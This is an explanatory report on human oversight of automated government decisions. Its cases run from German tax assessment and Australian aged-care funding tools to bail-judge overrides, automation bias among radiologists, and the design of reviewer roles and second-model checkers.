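German tax assessment has higher stakes, and the law sets out how cases reach a person. Section 155(4) of the *Fiscal Code of Germany*, in the Federal Ministry of Finance's English translation of the code as it stood in 2017, lets tax offices assess a return fully automatically unless something in it gives cause for an official to handle it personally.

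Section 88(5) allows software to judge which returns need further investigation, and it sets four minimum conditions:

- The system must select enough cases at random for officials to review comprehensively.
- Officials must review the cases that the system picks out.
- Officials must be able to select cases themselves.
- The authorities must regularly review whether the system is meeting its objectives.

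Each of these conditions can catch cases that the others miss. The software may have no reason to stop a restaurant owner's return, but an official who knows that the street was closed for half the year can pull it for review. Random selection also reaches returns that neither the software nor the official flagged, so it can find errors that the software made with high confidence.

Taxpayers can also request that an official handle their case. Under section 150(7) of the German tax code, any return that could lead to a fully automated assessment must include a section or data field for information that, in the taxpayer's view, calls for an official. Section 155(4) treats an entry there as a reason for personal handling, and the German text in Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung* contains the same rule. Because the standard is the taxpayer's view, the software does not first assess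 whether the explanation is good enough. The official may still reach the same result.

The field matters even more when the tax office relies on figures from employers or insurers. Under section 150(7), such figures count as the taxpayer's own unless the taxpayer enters something different in the field provided. Tax offices normally let people comment before departing from their return to their disadvantage. But according to Bundestag Research Services' *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026), they should skip this step when they use data that a third party had to report electronically. A taxpayer whose employer reported the wrong wage therefore does best to say so on the return, because anyone who leaves the field empty may first learn of the problem from the assessment.

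The software's method for picking cases is secret. The tax code forbids publishing the details if that could endanger consistent and lawful taxation, since people would learn what they can get away with. Braun Binder (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, could therefore only presume that the systems use AI, although a summary by the University of Antwerp describes them as machine learning. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the system flags some kinds of taxpayer more often than their errors justify.

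Most returns still involve an official. osna.fm's *Tax Return Processing Delays Rise in Germany, Prompting Calls for Judicial Reform* gives the fully automated share as nearly 23% in 2025, up from just under 22% a year earlier. This is slow progress compared with a system that decides four cases in five, and it leaves the tax offices with many people who know how to assess a return.

### Home care in Arkansas and Australia

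Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people live at home. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to set the hours of care. After that, the nurse still visited but filled in a questionnaire, and an algorithm used the answers to place the person in a category with a fixed number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the algorithm cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, from 56 hours a week to 32. When she protested, the nurse could only tell her that the computer had decided.

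The algorithm calculated each person's hours from about 60 facts, so nothing else about the person could affect the result. Even those facts could be misleading. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for the recipients, found that an assessor had recorded an amputee as having no foot problems, because the foot was missing. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few. In 2018 a state judge stopped the state from using the algorithm because it had not given proper public notice of the change.

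A nurse who knew the person's needs took part in each of these cases, but the state had removed her power to act on what she saw. It had no category of case that the algorithm should not decide, so there were no cases to refer to a person.

Australia has repeated much of this design. An assessor collects information about an older person's health and circumstances and enters it in the Integrated Assessment Tool, whose algorithm sets the level of home care funding. Under the department's early guidance, assessors would be able to override the result, but Liao reports that the government removed this function before the tool went live. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard evidence that the government made this decision in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, with effect from 1 November 2025.

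Officials called delegates formally approve access to services and decide the classification, according to emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). However, the law requires delegates to use the methods in the rules, which direct them to the algorithm's result, so they have no power to change the decisions they sign.

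EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Commonwealth Ombudsman's findings of 26 October. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute a different decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The investigation did not test how often the tool is wrong. The department argues that standard rules distribute limited money consistently, and it cites 22,000 trials of the tool's questions in 2023. The Ombudsman replied that those trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

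Requests for review offer a little evidence about errors. Liao counts 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59% of these 224. People withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The 59% is not an error rate for the tool, because the department completes more than 200,000 assessments a year and the people who ask for a review are likely to be those with a good case. It does suggest that assessors who disagree with the tool often have good reason to.

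The government's first remedy was to let assessors reopen an assessment and amend their answers. Critics quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* call this a workaround. It helps if the assessor made a mistake on the form. But if every answer was correct and the funding is still plainly too low, the assessor can use it only by entering false answers until the algorithm produces the right level. The department would then lose accurate records of what people need.

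Assessors still cannot override the tool. Senators voted in July to let them do so, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), but the Ombudsman found in October that the law still gave them no authority to do it. In late November a parliamentary committee also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review is due in the first half of that year.

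The department's worry about consistency is fair. If every assessor can raise the funding, generous assessors will, and two people with the same needs will again get different care. But an override with written reasons leaves a record, which the department could use to find the generous assessors or to see that the algorithm repeatedly sets funding too low for people with a particular illness.

### When the queue grows

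A referral helps only if someone reviews it. Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases a day and refers 10% of them, and staff can review 110 a day. On a normal day, staff have time for 10 more cases than the system refers. If it refers 160 one Monday, staff will need five normal days to clear the 50 left over.

If referrals rise to 12%, staff receive 120 cases a day and clear 110, so the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 20 working days the backlog is 200, and a new case still waits less than two days. If these rates continue for a year of 250 working days, the wait will be over 22 days.

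A system that is getting worse can push referrals up much further, because unfamiliar cases score low and set off triggers. Fewer staff may also be clearing the queue, because some of them are looking for the fault:

| | Referred per day | Cleared per day | Backlog after 20 days | Wait for a new case | Time to clear the backlog once referrals return to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals at 12% | 120 | 110 | 200 | 1.8 days | 20 days |
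| Referrals at 15% | 150 | 110 | 800 | 7.3 days | 80 days |
| Referrals at 15%, some staff looking for the fault | 150 | 90 | 1,200 | 13.3 days | 120 days |

The last column assumes that all reviewers are back at work on the queue, clearing 110 cases a day. The backlog from a four-week fault still lasts nearly six months, because that is only 10 more cases than arrive each day. An agency that plans to employ just enough reviewers for a normal month is in effect accepting a backlog this long after such a fault.

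A short review queue doesn't prove that the system is working. Under concept drift, the system's confidence scores may stay high even as its answers become wrong, so few of those cases reach a reviewer.

The quickest way to shorten a queue is to lower the confidence threshold. If a manager moves it from 95% to 90%, referrals drop the same day. Chow's rule seems to support this, since a long wait makes each referral less worthwhile and so justifies automating more cases. But the rule relies on the confidence scores. If the system has degraded, the agency has least reason to trust those scores, and lowering the threshold would automate its most doubtful cases. Lowering it should therefore require a fresh audit of the cases that would no longer be referred, and the decision should not belong to the manager whose performance depends on the length of the queue.

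Other remedies take longer but carry less risk. Do Nascimento gives the example of New Zealand's police, who had a backlog of 5,000 non-emergency reports. They reduced it by managing all the cases centrally and letting software assign them, and a response that could once take two weeks came within four hours. In Australia, after reports that 120,000 older people were waiting for an aged-care assessment, the department moved referrals to assessment organisations with more capacity, according to The Weekly SOURCE's *Aged care assessments like a lottery with department forced to reallocate referrals*. Everyone in that queue needed an assessor, so it was not a queue of unusual cases, but the remedy would work for one if another team had spare people who knew the subject.

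### Who waits, and what to measure

The system's confidence tends to be lower for applicants with variable income, mixed documents, an unusual address or a less common way of writing, so they are more likely to be sent to the queue. Do Nascimento fears that it will fill with the citizens who already find government hardest to deal with. In the invented example of two groups above, the system referred 40% of the minority and 17% of the majority. Even if every referral was right, the minority would have waited more often.

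German tax processing times are weak evidence of the same pattern. Berlin and Saxony process employees' returns in under 40 days on average, but no state does so for the self-employed and business owners, according to osna.fm. But these returns are more complicated and would take longer in any system.

As do Nascimento points out, a system that makes 80% of cases faster can still make the other 20% slower and less predictable, and the agency will report an improvement because the average is better. He proposes that agencies publish the state of their review queues on a dashboard from the first day. It would show how many cases the system refers to reviewers, broken down by type, language, channel and region, how many cases each qualified reviewer has, and how often reviewers change the result.

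For waiting times, he recommends the 90th percentile and the age of the oldest case as well as the median. Suppose reviewers closed 170 cases after one day each and 30 after 60 days. The median of one day looks excellent, but the 90th percentile is 60 days. Such a gap arises easily when reviewers have a daily target, because they will open the simple files first.

The dashboard should also count people who withdraw or stop replying. They leave the queue just as people who get a decision do, so a service that wears applicants out will appear to be catching up. More than a third of the finalised Australian review requests ended in withdrawal. Some of those people may have received what they wanted by another route, and others may have been too old or too ill to continue, but a count of closed cases would not distinguish between them.

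Do Nascimento suggests a 30-day trial before launch, on past cases or on live cases that staff are also deciding in the usual way, to measure daily referrals, waiting times and reversals. The agency would then set a maximum time for a case to wait in the queue and decide whether exceeding it would mean adding staff, changing the threshold or halting the automation. Thirty days is rather short, because it can miss a tax deadline or the start of the university year, and a backlog growing by 10 cases a day is easy to dismiss in its first month. Gipuzkoa's test lasted seven months, although its system only sorted post.

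### Pausing harmful action

The harm caused by a wait for review depends on what happens in the meantime. A claimant whose payments continue can put up with a two-week wait. If the agency stops the payments when the system refers the case to a person, the referral has the same effect as a refusal, but the claimant may have no decision to appeal against.

Do Nascimento therefore proposes a "safe-hold rule". When a system refers a case with serious consequences, the agency should normally take no harmful action until a person has reviewed it. Benefits continue, deadlines pause, and nobody counts as non-compliant because the system referred their case. He allows exceptions where public safety requires immediate action. HMRC has moved some way towards this by giving Child Benefit claimants a month to reply before it suspends a payment.

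Continuing payments until a person has reviewed the case means paying some people who turn out to be ineligible, but stopping payments to eligible people can do more harm. Suppose 200 claimants are waiting, half of them ineligible, and each receives £20 a day. Continuing to pay costs the agency £2,000 a day in overpayments, while stopping takes £2,000 a day from the 100 who are eligible. The agency can try to recover an overpayment, but a family that misses its rent can lose its home. Continuing to pay also means that a slow queue costs the agency money, and the agency decides how many reviewers to employ. If payments stopped during the review, the agency would save money on every day of delay.

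The objection is stronger where most referred cases are ineligible or where the money is hard to recover. A right to be paid until the review ends also gives some people a reason to prolong it. An agency can limit both problems by giving claimants a deadline for sending evidence, as long as the time a file spends waiting for staff doesn't count towards the deadline.

A pause helps new applicants much less, because they have no existing payment to protect and receive no money while they wait. They need either a fast review or a provisional decision that the agency can correct later. German tax law allows provisional decisions of this kind. A tax office that cannot examine a return in time may issue the assessment straight away with a note that it remains subject to review. Until the office lifts the note or the time limit expires, it can change the assessment, and the taxpayer can ask it to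 do so.

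## How well reviewers catch errors

Sending a case to a human reviewer, or pausing harmful action until someone has read the file, helps only if that person decides correctly. A reviewer can err by leaving a wrong decision in place or by overturning a right one.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer reads them all and corrects 6 of the 10, but she also changes 5% of the 990 correct decisions, which adds about 50 errors. Her review raises the number of wrong decisions from 10 to about 54.

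Her sensitivity, the share of wrong decisions she corrects, is 60%. Her false override rate, the share of right decisions she changes, is 5%. She ends up with the right answer in about 95% of cases, which would be good work in many offices, but the system was right in 99%. If e is the system's error rate, s the reviewer's sensitivity and f her false override rate, review reduces the number of errors only when

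e × s > (1 − e) × f

The same reviewer has very different effects on different systems:

| System's error rate | Wrong before review, per 1,000 | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 50 | 54 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 48 | 68 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |

The reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces once the system's error rate reaches just under 8%. This is a strong argument for having the system refer only its doubtful cases to her. If a fifth of those cases would have been wrong, her review reduces errors by 80 per 1,000 files instead of increasing them by 44.

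The count gives every error the same weight. Suppose instead that all 1,000 decisions are refusals, and that a wrong refusal costs £900 and a wrong payment £150, as before. Correcting 6 wrong refusals saves £5,400, but overturning 50 right ones costs £7,500. The review still loses money, but it would save money overall if the reviewer overturned only 3% of the right refusals. An agency can therefore tolerate more false overrides when they favour the claimant.

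Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who reads 40 cases a day sees about two wrong decisions a week, out of 200. She would be right 99% of the time if she agreed with everything, and she seldom hears about the errors she missed, so she sees almost no benefit from reading carefully.

Reviewers may be worst at catching errors when the system performs worst. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

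### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias lowers a reviewer's sensitivity. It can lead her to do nothing because the system raised no alert (an omission error), or to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (a commission error). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises the false override rate because people disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are.

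*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as reading a scan or a cockpit display, where a person could in principle establish the truth. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best model makes many visible mistakes. Benefit decisions include both kinds of task, such as checking what a claimant earned in March and predicting whether she will find work by June.

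### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls reporting child abuse and neglect decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, using county records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the case appears as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

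For a time, a fault made some of the tool's database queries return zero for families who did have a history, so some scores were too low and others too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared the workers' choices with both the displayed score and the correct one. It would be unethical to give a child abuse hotline wrong scores as an experiment, so the fault gave researchers a rare chance to see how trained staff handle bad output in real cases.

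Workers investigated 66% of the cases displayed as mandatory, but only 57% of those wrongly displayed that way. They investigated almost 60% of the cases whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with about 30% of other cases with the same displayed scores. They seem to have chosen well, because the social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores should have been higher and 15% of the others.

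The workers did take the tool into account. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, up from 58% before.

The workers were much less likely to correct scores that were too high. They still investigated most of the families whose cases were wrongly displayed as mandatory, and below the highest scores, an overestimate made little difference to their choices. They may have been partly deliberate in this, since closing a case wrongly can leave a child in danger, and closing a mandatory one also meant asking a supervisor. But a needless investigation is a serious matter for a family. The study measures errors against the recalculated score, which is also a prediction, and most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones.

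The workers had evidence that didn't come from the tool. They heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which showed the family's history even when the tool had counted it as zero. They had also made these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. Michigan's fraud investigators relied on the computer's own wage calculation in most of the cases behind their 44% reversal rate, so they had no independent check on it.

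Even so, the workers seem to have corrected individual cases without realising the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. They might also have trusted that display and stopped opening the original records.

### Radiologists and false suggestions

A 2023 experiment with radiologists gave a much worse result. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

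| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the 60-percentage-point gap could arise because the images with wrong suggestions were harder, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

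*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the figures do not carry over directly to hospitals, because the system was simulated. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were also wrong, an unacceptable rate for a working tool. Experiments need many errors, or they would take years. For example, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, used equal numbers of cancer and healthy cases, while ordinary screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. Radiologists who keep seeing bad suggestions may grow suspicious, so the bias could be stronger in everyday work, where errors are rare.

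Later research suggests that experience can protect readers better than this. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The groups were tiny, but *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar pattern among trainee radiologists. Misleading estimates from a language model nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on malignant cases, while advanced trainees' accuracy held steady.

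This is awkward for an agency that automates its simple cases, because new staff used to gain their experience on them.

### Hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether reviewers would stop a biased system. The participants were 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They each chose between two applicants 12 times and were paid according to how one of the applicants they chose had performed. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to return.

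Some professionals chose without AI. Others received grades from either a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account or a "fair" one that did not. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both equally, but not very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than colleagues who worked without the AI, though most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance algorithm aversion.

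Reviewers ignored the AI too often to benefit from its accuracy, but its bias still affected their decisions. Professionals slightly favoured women when working alone but discriminated against them when using the generic AI, which favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference by nationality, and reviewers kept overriding it in favour of the kinds of applicant they had said they preferred.

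In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that a wider system that also monitors outcomes must replace individual checks. A more recent hiring experiment at the University of Washington had similar results. People picked three of five candidates with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions, and their choices mirrored the bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The suggestions were again simulated.

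### Judges who overrule a risk score

American bail judges often override algorithms, so their records show what happens when reviewers use that power. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

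A lenient judge will see more misconduct even if she chooses well, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if she had released the 80 with the lowest scores. Because the court assigned cases more or less at random, they could use other judges' records to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

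Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than random overrides would have done.

Both groups of judges had similar politics and years of experience, and they used the information in the score in much the same way. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The better judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker ones gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges also released fewer unrelated defendants. The sample included only 62 judges, so this explanation is less certain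 than the overall result.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 bail hearings from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw a risk assessment and its recommendation in about half of the hearings. Seeing them raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation from 70% to 75% but did not significantly improve the decisions. Always following the tool would have led to worse decisions than the judge made alone, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A language model on its own also did worse than the judge.

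Angelova and colleagues compare who is better at telling risky defendants from safe ones at a fixed release rate, whereas the Dane County trial tests the tool's recommendations as issued. A tool can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend too much bail if its threshold is too low. A judge who overrides it can then improve the result without being better at predicting risk.

Judges' overrides have also had mixed effects. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how judges in Kentucky ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap. In Virginia, a sentencing tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges prevented some of that harm by departing from its recommendations.

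*Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, finds no sign that judges rely too much on such tools. In Virginia the tool's influence shrank over time. But a recommendation can influence judges for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who follows the tool gets less of the blame if the decision turns out badly. A junior benefits official has at least as much reason as a judge to want that protection.

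### When people improve on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

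| Comparison | Effect of combining people and AI |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| With the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| With the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with one set of experiments. The AI was right 73% of the time when classifying hotel reviews as fake or genuine, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. The AI was also right 73% of the time when identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%. This is probably because people who know birds can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who can't spot fake reviews have no basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

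This is a problem for the usual arrangement, in which an agency adopts a system because it outperforms the staff and then asks the same staff to correct it. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

The average covers very varied experiments, many with students or online workers. In most of them the human and the AI saw much the same material, whereas the Allegheny workers had also heard the call. AI has improved greatly since 2023, so human reviewers probably now make results worse on more tasks, but an agency still running a fixed rule from 2015 has not benefited from that progress.

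### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such oversight. He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight these policies call for. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because they reassure the public and let agencies adopt systems that nobody should use.

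Human oversight policies also shift blame onto the people who use the algorithm. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that if policymakers would trust an algorithm only with frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

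Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to make a written case that an algorithm suits the decision and that the one it has chosen is reliable. If it plans to rely on reviewers, it would have to show by experiment that they can do the job, first with members of the public and then with its own staff. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm, since too much human involvement could make the decisions worse.

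One reply is that Green defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement at the moment of an individual decision. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals of oversight: taking over when the system reaches its limits, detecting errors, and achieving better results together than the person or the system could alone. Much of the discouraging evidence concerns the third, which is the hardest to achieve. When software cannot decide a claim because the income records contradict each other, the official who takes over does not have to outperform it.

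It is also open to dispute whether human review of automated decisions should be compared with full automation or with people working alone. If the law or public opinion rules out full automation, an agency's alternative may be unaided staff, who also make many mistakes. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI did much better than people alone. Green would leave the decision to people when the evidence is unclear, but that is safe only if people decide well.

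A council that approves a system before launch cannot foresee a change in the law or an unannounced update to a language model, and its vote could give the same false comfort that Green finds in oversight rules. He asks agencies to keep monitoring how staff use the system, but that relies on the agency continuing long after the vote.

Green's argument about legitimacy is stronger than his argument about what people can do. The Allegheny study, which he acknowledges, shows that reviewers can correct a faulty score under the right conditions. But few oversight rules require those conditions, and HMRC's temporary staff did not have them. Green demands evidence in advance, and a small trial with those staff and a few hundred travel matches would have been enough to expose the problem.

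### The case for dropping individual review

Where a model is clearly more accurate than its reviewers, the strongest argument for ending routine review is that it harms the people it should protect, because each override is more likely to worsen a decision than improve it. Research on bail decisions suggests how large this harm could be. *Man and machine* describes a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm could have cut crime by released defendants (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

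Review also takes up scarce staff time. Five minutes on each of 20,000 decisions a month takes almost 1,670 hours. The monthly audit of 400 decisions takes 200 hours. The agency could use the other 1,470 hours for half-hour reviews of about 2,900 difficult cases.

Judges may weigh less of the information in a file than they believe. *Man and machine* reports an experiment in which a rule using just two factors best described the bail decisions of three-quarters of the judges. This result is relevant to the argument, often made by opponents, that only a person can weigh everything in a file.

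Ending human review loses very little when the reviewer would make the same error as the system, either because she reads the same faulty record or because she follows the same outdated rule, as in Australia's unlawful payment cancellations. But the errors remain, and they can also make the system look better than its reviewers. This would happen if an agency treated Robodebt's false debts as the correct answers when scoring both. An agency therefore needs correct answers established from original documents before it can conclude that the system is better.

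Unfamiliar cases are a stronger objection. A model that easily outperforms people on average may do no better than guessing on the few cases unlike its training data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data and unusual facts as reasons to let a person override a rule. If the system recognises such cases, it can refer them to a person. Otherwise, someone has to spot the problem by reading the file or the applicant has to raise it, and a reviewer clicking through 20,000 files is not very likely to notice.

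Partial automation therefore has better support than full automation. Rambachan, whose work is also reviewed in *Man and machine*, found that an algorithm clearly improved decisions when it replaced judges only where they made systematic mistakes. When it replaced them everywhere, the result depended on how one weighed different kinds of error. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance. The average gain was 0.22, but this estimate is too uncertain to prove much.

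An agency has good grounds to end routine human sign-off where independent audits find few errors in the automated decisions and its own reviewers make more errors on the same files. It should keep the audits, the referrals of unusual cases and the applicant's right to ask for a person. It should demand much stronger evidence before ending sign-off where a wrong decision would do severe harm before anyone could reverse it.

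### A second model as checker

A second model could read every decision instead. It does not get bored when errors are rare, and it costs little per case. Its best use is probably to choose what people read. Suppose a system makes 20,000 decisions, of which 400 are wrong. A checker flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones, and the reviewer from the first example, with her 60% sensitivity and 5% false override rate, decides the flagged cases. The last row assumes that the checker cannot detect half of the errors, because it relies on the same faulty data as the first model:

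| | Files she reads | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| She reads everything | 20,000 | 240 | 980 | 1,140 |
| She reads what the checker flags | 752 | 216 | 20 | 204 |
| The same, with half the errors hidden from the checker | 572 | 108 | 20 | 312 |

The reviewer is harmful without the checker but useful with it, because nearly half of the files she then reads contain an error. She would probably also be more alert, an effect not included in the table.

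In the last row, the checker still helps, but it catches only 45% of the errors. Shared errors may be common. Two language models trained on much the same text are likely to misread some of the same letters, and two models given the same false income figure will both calculate the wrong benefit. If the agency tests the checker only on the kinds of error it can detect, the agency will report a catch rate of 90% and won't know about the shared errors.

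A checker is more useful if it works from different evidence than the original decision used. A checker that compares the decision with the claimant's payslips can find a false figure from an employer. A simple program, which need not use AI, can find an outdated rule by applying the current statute. Running the original model again mostly shows where its answers vary.

A model that checks another model's decisions also has difficulty with unfamiliar cases. If the two models come from different developers and learned from different data, disagreement between them is a useful sign that a case is unusual and should go to a person. Agreement is less informative, because both models may have seen nothing like the claimant's situation. The checking model also cannot phone the claimant about a fact missing from the file unless the agency builds a system for that.

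## Designing the oversight role

The hotline workers in Allegheny County had their own evidence and the authority to disagree with the score, while HMRC's temporary staff had little besides the travel match. How well reviewers catch errors therefore depends on how their employer sets up the job, as well as on their ability.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing a system is effective only if she can change the outcome (causal power), knows enough to see when she should (epistemic access), controls her own attention and choices (self-control), and wants to do the job properly (fitting intentions). These four conditions come from philosophical analysis and have no fixed threshold, but they help explain why a particular arrangement fails.

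### What each condition requires

To give reviewers power, an organisation must let them change, delay or stop a decision, and must then act on what they do. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for an option that makes no real difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an action that the workplace ignores by default. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar failure at Ofqual, the British exam regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

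Reviewers also need the evidence in the case, training in the subject and a list of the system's known faults. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a score that predicts severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, many of them lacked the training to interpret it, and some followed it without question.

Self-control includes the freedom to use one's own judgement and the ability to stay attentive. A manager who forbids overrides takes away that freedom, and a badly designed job can make it impossible to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. An organisation therefore has to give overseers written permission to disagree, as well as varied work, breaks and reasonable hours.

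Bad incentives are probably more common among reviewers than bad intentions. The EDPS reports that performance targets in Robodebt prioritised the number of debt notices over their accuracy, so many employees processed notices without a proper review. A reviewer's duties can also conflict. A personnel manager who has to invite the strongest candidates may be reluctant to correct an unfair ranking if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper. An organisation can give the duty of correcting rankings to somebody else.

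Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) uses a similar list in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, which recommends examining a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

### Poland's job-seeker profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the algorithm used 24 facts about each person, some from the registration form and the rest from an interview. Staff had to fit people's answers into fixed options, such as choosing the main obstacle to finding work from a list of 22. About two-thirds of people went into the second profile, which gave access to the most help. Around 30% went into the third, for people with serious difficulties such as illness or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them.

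The adviser could accept or refuse the computer's choice. Advisers overrode it in just under 1% of cases in early statistics, and the rate stayed below 4% in later figures. They mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. The EDPS adds that they had too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that the screen made it hard to judge whether a result suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

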